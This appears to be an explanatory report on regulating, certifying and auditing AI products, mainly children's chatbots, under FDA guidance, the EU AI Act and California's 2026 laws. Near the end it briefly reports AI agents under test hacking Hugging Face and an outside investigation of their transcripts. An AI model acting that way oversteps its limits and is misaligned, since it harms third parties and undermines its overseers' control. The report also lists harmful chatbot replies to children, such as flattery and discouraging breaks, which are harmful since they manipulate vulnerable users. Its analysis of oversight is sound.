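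The FDA's discussion paper suggests examining a generative device much as the medical profession examines a doctor, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). The device would first take standard tests in areas such as recognizing emergencies, resisting manipulation and staying reliable in long conversations. Its maker would then check it in more realistic clinical settings and keep checking it after release. The tests would cover the finished device, not just the underlying model.

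After an update, the maker could retest the device on the same capabilities, possibly under a change plan. The FDA also asks how makers should handle updates from a model supplier. It suggests a voluntary, confidential file in which the supplier could describe its model and commit to announcing updates. The file would not authorize the model for any medical use (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). The FDA acknowledges that suppliers have little incentive to disclose this information.

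The FDA's most far-reaching question is whether it should accept more uncertainty before approval in return for better monitoring afterward. Innolitics, which helps companies through FDA review, strongly favors this. It argues that a study before release measures one version, while monitoring catches failures nobody could have predicted. This is a good reason to monitor but a weaker reason to test less beforehand, because monitoring finds failures only after they have reached patients. Accepting more uncertainty before approval makes most sense where mistakes are mild and easy to correct.

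Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, reports that the FDA has been reluctant to make this exchange for other devices, although its guidance allows it. She also objects that the paper doesn't explain how companies should set the design requirements that determine their pass marks. This gap is serious because two companies could run the same test on similar products and reach opposite verdicts.

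### What counts as a substantial modification in the EU

Under the AI Act, a company must complete a conformity assessment before it sells a high-risk AI system, to check that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on risk management, data, accuracy and human oversight. The company does this check itself for most stand-alone systems, but for some biometric systems and some AI in regulated products it needs a notified body, a certifier that a national authority has designated.

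A substantial modification requires a new assessment. Article 3 of the Act defines it as a change after sale that was not foreseen or planned in the first assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Under Article 43, changes to a system that continues to learn after sale are not substantial modifications if the company determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation for the first assessment. A company can therefore write something close to an FDA change plan into its documentation.

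It is less clear whether this would help the example chatbot. The explicit exemption is for systems that keep learning, but the chatbot's operator replaces one finished model with another. The operator would therefore have to argue that the replacement was foreseen in the first assessment. The Act doesn't specify how detailed the plan must be. A statement that "we will adopt newer models as they appear" covers the change in a sense, but gives an assessor nothing to check. A company that assesses itself also judges whether its own plan is good enough, whereas the FDA reviews every US plan before a company can use it.

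A notified body's certificate lasts at most five years for AI in regulated products and four for stand-alone systems. The body can renew the certificate after a reassessment, or suspend or withdraw it if the system stops complying. A chatbot's model may change several times a year, and a substantial modification requires a new assessment even if the certificate hasn't expired. A company that assesses itself doesn't receive a certificate from a notified body.

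None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, are in force. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they moved the start date to December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027.

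Most systems already on sale by the new dates will remain exempt until their design changes significantly. This could give operators a reason to keep an old model in service even if a newer one would be safer.

### Which children's products the EU rules cover

Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus* lists toys among the regulated products that can contain high-risk AI, but the Act doesn't treat every AI toy as high-risk.

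| Product | Probably high-risk? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot app for stories and general conversation | No | It has none of the uses on the Act's list |
| Tutor that assesses pupils, or uses their results to steer lessons | Yes | The list includes these uses in education |
| Toy that infers a child's feelings from her voice or face | Yes | The list includes emotion recognition based on biometric data |
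| Other talking toys | Depends on the toy | The AI must be a safety component or itself the regulated product, and toy law must require an outside assessment |

The example chatbot would therefore probably not need a conformity assessment, so a parent would have no AI Act certificate to look for. A tutor would need an assessment, but its maker could usually do it without an outside body.

Other parts of the Act do apply to ordinary chatbots. Companies must make clear to users that they are dealing with an AI, and may not exploit a child's age to distort the child's behavior in ways likely to cause significant harm. Since December 2, 2026, the duty to mark AI-generated content has also covered systems on the market before August, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. None of these duties requires an outsider to measure how often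 a chatbot fails.

### A change plan for the children's chatbot

A private certifier could still use a change plan for the chatbot. (California's 2026 laws have their own trigger for substantially modified chatbots.) Such a plan might look like this:

| Change | Required test | Effect on the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent block on a newly found dangerous reply | The filter test below, within 48 hours of release | Stays valid unless the test fails |
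| Other filter updates | Filter test before release | Stays valid if the update passes |
| New base model, or an edited system prompt with the same persona | Full repeat of the original certification tests | Covers the old version until the new one passes |
| New persona or age group | None under the plan | Ends for the changed product, and the operator must apply again |
| Any change released without the required test | – | Lapses on the day of release |

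The filter test can take little work because a filter only decides whether a child sees a reply that is already written. The operator runs both the certified filter and the new one on the replies from 100,000 randomly chosen conversations, including replies that the certified filter blocked. Reviewers then read only the replies on which the two filters disagree. If there are 400 of these and each takes a minute, the review takes less than seven hours.

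The update passes if the new filter lets through no harmful reply that the certified one blocked and wrongly blocks no more than an agreed number of harmless ones. The certifier could then be 95% confident that the update adds at most 3 bad conversations per 100,000, or 30 a day. If the certifier compared each filter only with the previous one, 20 updates could add as many as 600 bad conversations a day. It should instead compare every new filter with the certified one, as in the FDA's intensive care example.

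This shortcut doesn't work for a new model. Once the new model gives a different first reply, the child's stored second message no longer fits the conversation. Editing the system prompt causes the same problem, because one added sentence can change any reply. Operators who edit their prompts every week will dislike the full retest, but they can use the filter for urgent fixes.

The certifier could begin with shadow deployment, one of the methods in the FDA's discussion paper. The new model writes a reply to each real message, but the child sees only the old model's reply, so nobody is exposed to the new model. However, this method tests one reply at a time and would miss a harmful game that develops over twenty turns.

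The operator could then offer the new model, without the seal, to families who agree to try it, for 1% of conversations over two weeks. The certifier would judge 3,000 of these conversations and a separate sample about self-harm, as in the original certification. If the new model fails in 0.5% of conversations, the certifier would find the first failure after judging 200 on average, which would take about a day at 214 a day. By then, children would have had roughly 50 bad conversations, compared with about 5,000 in a day of full release. The volunteers may not be typical, so the certifier should keep monitoring after the full release.

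For a new model, the plan saves little testing. Its main benefit is that the operator can't argue for an easier test after seeing how the model performs. The operator needs a contract that keeps the old model available during the retest. If the supplier withdraws the old model and the new one fails, the operator has to take down the seal. The plan depends on the operator knowing about every change, so it also needs a backup way to detect undeclared ones.

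A new persona or age group is different because it changes what the product is for. A patient and cheerful homework helper might become a "best friend" with the same model and filter, but children would tell it different things and expect different answers. The old test results would be based on conversations unlike the ones children now have with it.

### Can a plan cover a model that nobody has seen?

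The FDA recommends that a change plan list specific changes, but the effects of switching to a new general-purpose model are hard to specify. The new model may be better at detecting distress but more prone to flattery, or more willing to discuss politics, and neither the operator nor the certifier can list all such differences in advance. On a strict reading of the FDA's guidance, "replace the base model" would be too vague to include.

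Alternatively, the plan can specify the test instead of the change. An Innolitics consultant told an FDA advisory committee in 2024 that a change plan was like "test-driven development, but you're getting your tests pre-approved". This works well for a failure rate, which a certifier can estimate from a random sample without knowing what causes the failures. The certifier approved the first model on the same kind of evidence, without being able to predict everything it would output.

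But a fixed test covers only what the old product could do. If the new model can create images, remember a child for months or message her when she has been away, a test of ordinary text conversations will miss the new risks. The plan should list the chatbot's permitted capabilities and require any new one to stay switched off until the certifier has added a test for it.

The standard may also miss a new kind of harm. For example, a new model might keep children talking for 40 minutes instead of 20, with replies that reviewers accept. The certifier should also compare the old and new models on measures that have no pass mark, such as conversation length, late-night use and how often children have to say goodbye twice. People should review any large difference before release, even if the new model has passed every test.

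The test's method and pass mark should stay fixed. But the certifier still needs new questions for each attempt and a larger sample after each failure, as when an operator tries several versions of its chatbot.

With these additions, a plan can reasonably cover a new base model if the certificate is limited to a measured failure rate under stated conditions. The plan can't support a claim that the chatbot still behaves as it did before. Even if both versions have the same failure rate, a parent whose child has grown attached to the old version may notice the difference immediately.

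## California's 2026 laws on AI auditors and children's chatbots

In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed three California laws on checking AI products. SB 1119 will soon require operators that replace the model behind a children's chatbot to assess the risks to children before releasing the new version in the state. SB 813 creates a state designation for expert auditors, and AB 1405 requires auditors to register. None of the three creates a seal or sets an acceptable failure rate.

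| Date | What begins or falls due |
|---|---|
| July 1, 2027 | Risk assessments and most protections for children under SB 1119 |
| January 1, 2028 | Deadline for the state's rules on designating expert auditors |
| January 1, 2029 | Auditor registry opens; unregistered audits become illegal; first child safety audits are due from the largest operators |
| January 1, 2032 | The audit duty extends to operators with under $500 million in yearly revenue |

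### Designated auditors under SB 813

SB 813 concerns "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), auditors that the state's Government Operations Agency will designate as experts in assessing AI risks. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), only requires the agency to finish its criteria and procedures by January 1, 2028, so the first designations could come later. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, gives that date as the deadline for certifying IVOs.

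An applicant must describe its qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods it plans to use. The agency must consider whether the applicant employs people with enough technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest and is not controlled by the companies it assesses. An IVO may charge those companies market rates, but it can't accept a fee that depends on the result.

The fee rule prevents a company from paying its auditor, say, $50,000 for a pass and $20,000 for a fail. But the company still chooses its auditor and can hire a more lenient one next time. Assigning auditors at random, as in Gujarat, would address this, but SB 813 doesn't provide for it.

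Each IVO must report to the agency and the legislature every year, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. The report must summarize the IVO's standards and methods, and disclose changes to its application and to any governance or funding that affects its independence. It doesn't have to disclose how many products the IVO assessed or how many had serious faults. The FTC requires COPPA safe harbor programs to summarize their assessment results, so California will know less about its IVOs' work than the FTC knows about the work of those programs.

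The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. The grounds it has to consider include:

- failure to follow appropriate standards
- material misrepresentations in an application or audit report
- conflicts of interest that impair independence
- inadequate records or lapses in cybersecurity
- conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence

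These are sensible grounds, but the law doesn't require anyone to redo part of an IVO's work. The agency would probably learn about a careless IVO from a complaint or a scandal.

No company has to use an IVO. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes the law as a "voluntary flexible framework". The law defines a covered audit as one that assesses the "internal controls, processes, or systems" a company needs to comply with state law. Such an audit is closer to a SOC 2 report than to a measured failure rate. An IVO could still test a chatbot's replies if its client agreed, since IVOs are designated for their expertise in assessing risks.

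### From a legal shield to a piece of evidence

The 2025 draft of SB 813 would have given certificates much more legal force. According to the official digest of that draft in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the attorney general would have designated private certifiers, called multistakeholder regulatory organizations, for renewable three-year terms. If a certified AI product injured someone or damaged property, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff rebutted that presumption. Pillsbury, a law firm, called this a "certification shield" and noted that it wouldn't cover intentional misconduct.

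Suppose a boy jumps from a window because a chatbot suggested it, and his parents sue the developer. Under the 2025 draft, they would have had to overcome the presumption, even though the developer held most of the evidence about how it built and tested the product. Under the enacted law, an audit that followed a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The developer can show the audit to the jury, and the parents can answer that the auditor looked only at procedures. The audit's protection is also much weaker than the deemed compliance that members of COPPA safe harbor programs receive.

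Dropping the presumption was probably wise. Like COPPA's legal protection, the presumption could have added to adverse selection, and developers would have chosen and paid their own certifiers. But without it, companies have less reason to volunteer for an audit.

Fathom, a nonprofit that sponsored the bill, promotes IVOs as a third way between "command and control" regulation and industry self-regulation. Fathom (2026) states that it takes no donations from corporations, including AI developers. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of the June 2026 draft, quotes two of the bill's other supporters. The Omidyar Network wanted the state to set outcomes, such as safety and privacy, and independent experts to verify them. The Alliance for Secure AI argued that technical requirements in a statute can become obsolete before they take effect, while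 a standing body can keep its standards current.

That draft would have created such a body, a seven-member commission that would write two levels of standards, one for compliance with state law and one for products that went well beyond it. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about healthcare, finance, transportation and every other field that uses AI. TechNet, a trade association, warned of a patchwork of state rules, since Ohio and Connecticut were considering their own schemes.

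The final law drops the commission and both levels of standards, although GovBuddy's summary above the enacted text still describes a commission. Instead, the agency will consider existing standards and convene working groups. This change largely meets the Chamber's objection but removes much of what the supporters wanted. The higher standard came closer than any other part of the bill to limiting the failure rate, because auditors would have assessed whether a product had "achieved and maintained" an appropriate level of risk.

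The commission would also have been part of a new agency headed by Rohit Chopra, who criticized the COPPA safe harbor programs when he was an FTC commissioner. The final law gives the work to a different agency.

### The auditor registry and Virginia's study

As enacted, *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) bars anyone from offering, selling or conducting a covered AI audit in California from January 1, 2029, unless they have registered with the state. Auditors must submit their standard operating procedure and explain the basis for any claim that their methods are accurate. The state will publish this information, with a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

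Several of the rules address actual or alleged failures elsewhere. A registered auditor can't audit a system or control that it materially designed, built or operated for the client. It must keep the records behind its conclusions for at least ten years, which would help an investigator check allegations like those against Delve. Its report must describe the audit's limitations, including any important gaps in the evidence or access it received. Anyone can report misconduct through the agency's website. If an auditor breaks the rules, the agency can remove it after giving it a chance to correct the problem.

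Before passing the law, the legislature weakened its rule on auditors taking jobs with clients. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law bars an individual from seeking or accepting such a job only while working on the audit.

Registration could be expensive. The final law allows fees up to the reasonable cost of running the program. In 2025 the Government Operations Agency estimated that cost at $5 million to $10 million a year, based on an earlier draft of the law, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). If 50 auditors registered and their fees covered the full estimate, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. A large accounting firm could afford this more easily than a small nonprofit with expertise in children's chatbots.

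Virginia considered a similar model but ordered only a study. Its bill, as first introduced, would have had a state agency license IVOs, according to VPAP's *HB797* (2026). The version that Governor Abigail Spanberger signed in April, reproduced in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Uncodified Acts* (2026), requires a legislative commission to evaluate whether a framework for IVOs is feasible and report by November 1, 2026. The commission must consider whether "identifiable and measurable metrics" exist for determining levels of risk, a question California's legislature did not settle before it created the designation.

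### The risk assessment in SB 1119

SB 1119, also called Adam's Law, covers companion chatbots, which probably include the example chatbot if it can sustain a relationship with a child. The law protects everyone under 18, and an operator can avoid most of its requirements by determining users' ages and excluding children. Whether the law covers chatbot toys won't matter until 2031, because California bans their sale until then.

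GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the enacted text. Before an operator releases a new or substantially modified chatbot, it must document a risk assessment that includes:

- a summary of the results of any evaluation of each type of harm the law covers, including physical harm and severe psychological harm
- the evaluation methods, with the public benchmarks and research the operator consulted
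- a justification if the operator used only public benchmarks
- any child safety experts or organizations it consulted about new methods

The operator must then take reasonable measures to reduce each risk it found. The law doesn't specify how many conversations to test or what failure rate is too high, but it discourages operators from relying only on public benchmarks, whose questions a developer can train on.

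A substantial modification is any update that "materially changes" the chatbot's functionality or performance. Unlike the EU's AI Act, the law makes no exception for changes the operator planned in advance. A new base model would usually count, and a new system prompt could too. But the operator decides whether a change is material, and the law doesn't address cases where the supplier replaces a model without notice. A chatbot already available on July 1, 2027, appears to need no assessment until its next substantial modification.

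Other duties apply from that date even if the chatbot doesn't change. By default, an operator must switch off push notifications and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, and limit children to one hour a session and two hours a day. Only parents can change these settings. Memory may be on by default for users aged 16 and 17 if the operator adds effective safeguards.

The operator must also take "reasonable measures" to stop the chatbot from giving children 14 kinds of replies. These include encouraging self-harm, simulating romantic interest, flattering a child excessively and claiming to have emotions. They also include discouraging a child from taking breaks, as Miko 3 sometimes did. A tester can check the time limits exactly with a clock. But an operator could argue that its measures were reasonable even if the chatbot sometimes gave one of these replies, so prosecutors and courts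 will have to decide how many failures are too many.

### Does anyone have to test the chatbot's replies?

The largest operators must have an audit done by January 1, 2029, for each companion chatbot that children can use. Chatbots released after that date must be audited before release. Operators must then repeat the audit every two years. They also need an audit before substantially modifying a chatbot if their own risk assessment shows an increased risk to children. This gives them an incentive to test less thoroughly, because thorough testing is more likely to reveal a new risk and require them to pay for an audit.

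The law doesn't require an auditor to talk to the chatbot. It defines the audit as an assessment of "internal controls, processes, and systems", and the auditor reports whether the operator has established and followed policies that comply with the law. The report must include documentation of the testing done to see whether the operator's safeguards work. The most natural reading is that the operator may do this testing itself. The auditor has a right to documents but no explicit right to conversation logs, the model or test accounts.

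A careful auditor could still test the chatbot as an ordinary customer, but reading the operator's test results and confirming that staff followed the procedures would probably satisfy the law.

SB 1119 contains two versions of its audit section, and the weaker one applies because AB 1405 became law. The stronger version would have required the lead auditor to certify the results under penalty of perjury and barred operators from making audit fees depend on the result. AB 1405 requires a signed statement that the audit followed its rules, but it doesn't mention perjury or expressly ban such fees. Such a fee would probably still violate its general rule against financial interests that impair independence.

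The timing of the two laws also leaves an early gap in the rules on auditor independence. AB 1405's independence rules apply to registered auditors, and the state will issue registration numbers from January 1, 2029. The first audits of existing chatbots are due by that day, so auditors will probably do most of the auditing in 2028, before those rules apply to them. SB 1119 requires these auditors to be independent, but the version now in force doesn't define independence.

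### Who reads the report, and what a violation costs

The operator receives the full report and writes the summaries that other people see. It sends one to the attorney general within 30 business days, which a company officer confirms, but not under penalty of perjury. It posts a "high-level" summary on its website within 90 days. The attorney general can obtain the full report for cause, with reasonable redactions, and can use it for enforcement but must otherwise keep it confidential. GovBuddy's summary of the bill mentions an annual public report by the attorney general, but the enacted text doesn't require one.

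So a parent will read only the operator's account of the audit. AB 1405 requires the auditor to state the audit's limitations, but SB 1119 doesn't explicitly require the operator to repeat them in either summary, so the public may not find out if the auditor never saw a real conversation.

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. If an operator negligently failed to take reasonable measures against self-harm content and this affected 500 children, the penalty could reach $2.5 million. Children who suffer actual harm, or their parents, can also sue over failures in safeguards such as the crisis protocol, default settings and measures against harmful replies, but they can't sue under this law just because an operator skipped its risk assessment or audit.

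The $500 million revenue threshold will exempt many makers of children's chatbots from audits until 2032. Starting in July 2027, they will still have to assess risks and protect children, but no outsider will have to check that they do.

### An investigation that used $400,000 of credits

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with help from another research group, Redwood Research. Three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents posted and about 1,300 long transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions.

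METR accepted no payment but used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models, according to its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). There was too much material for three people to read, so AI agents did much of the analysis, although they were often unreliable. According to the article on McNerney's website, the model used for the analysis came from the same family as one that took part in the attack. Ideally, an investigator would also use an unrelated model, in case models from the same family share blind spots.

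OpenAI also decided which dates and questions were in scope, and could redact any non-public information other than the general terms of the work. METR stated in its report that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The researchers acknowledged that they had worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some of their wording and redactions, but they stood by their conclusions. An auditor that accepts no fee can therefore still depend on a company's goodwill for access.

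A children's chatbot would cost far less to check than an advanced agent. The credits work out at about $300 per transcript, though they also paid for other experiments. Reading 3,000 ordinary conversations would take 150 hours and cost $9,000 at an assumed $60 an hour, or $3 each. So the cost of investigating advanced agents is a poor reason to leave conversation tests out of child safety audits.

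It is a better reason to change how auditors are funded. The Assembly committee's analysis quotes a June 2026 proposal from Anthropic for government or pooled funding, so that evaluators don't depend financially on any one developer. California's three laws don't provide for either kind of funding.

### Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Some evaluators now have more access than California's laws would give an auditor. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. The team's six members have company equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic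 can't veto the team's findings but can require certain sensitive details to be redacted.

OpenAI followed a month later with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Each works within an agreed scope. Transluce's staff, for example, will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's own tests detect behavior such as deception and manipulation, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

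Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought the program fell far short of this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but agreed that the access didn't match the promise.

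A dispute over access followed within weeks. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had described a four-month project in which six people would study models during training, evaluation and internal use. In early December, Apollo's Alex Meinke wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterization. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

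Apollo negotiated the right to publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work. Auditors of children's chatbots should have the same right, because under SB 1119 an operator can impose confidentiality on its auditor and write the public summary itself. An auditor who received only policy documents could then tell parents so.

Evaluators inside a model supplier could also check things that a chatbot's certifier can't check from outside, such as whether the supplier trains on children's messages after parents have refused permission, or whether it has changed a model without telling its customers. Apollo's and Transluce's projects concern other risks, but a supplier that already hosts evaluators could add these checks at little extra cost.
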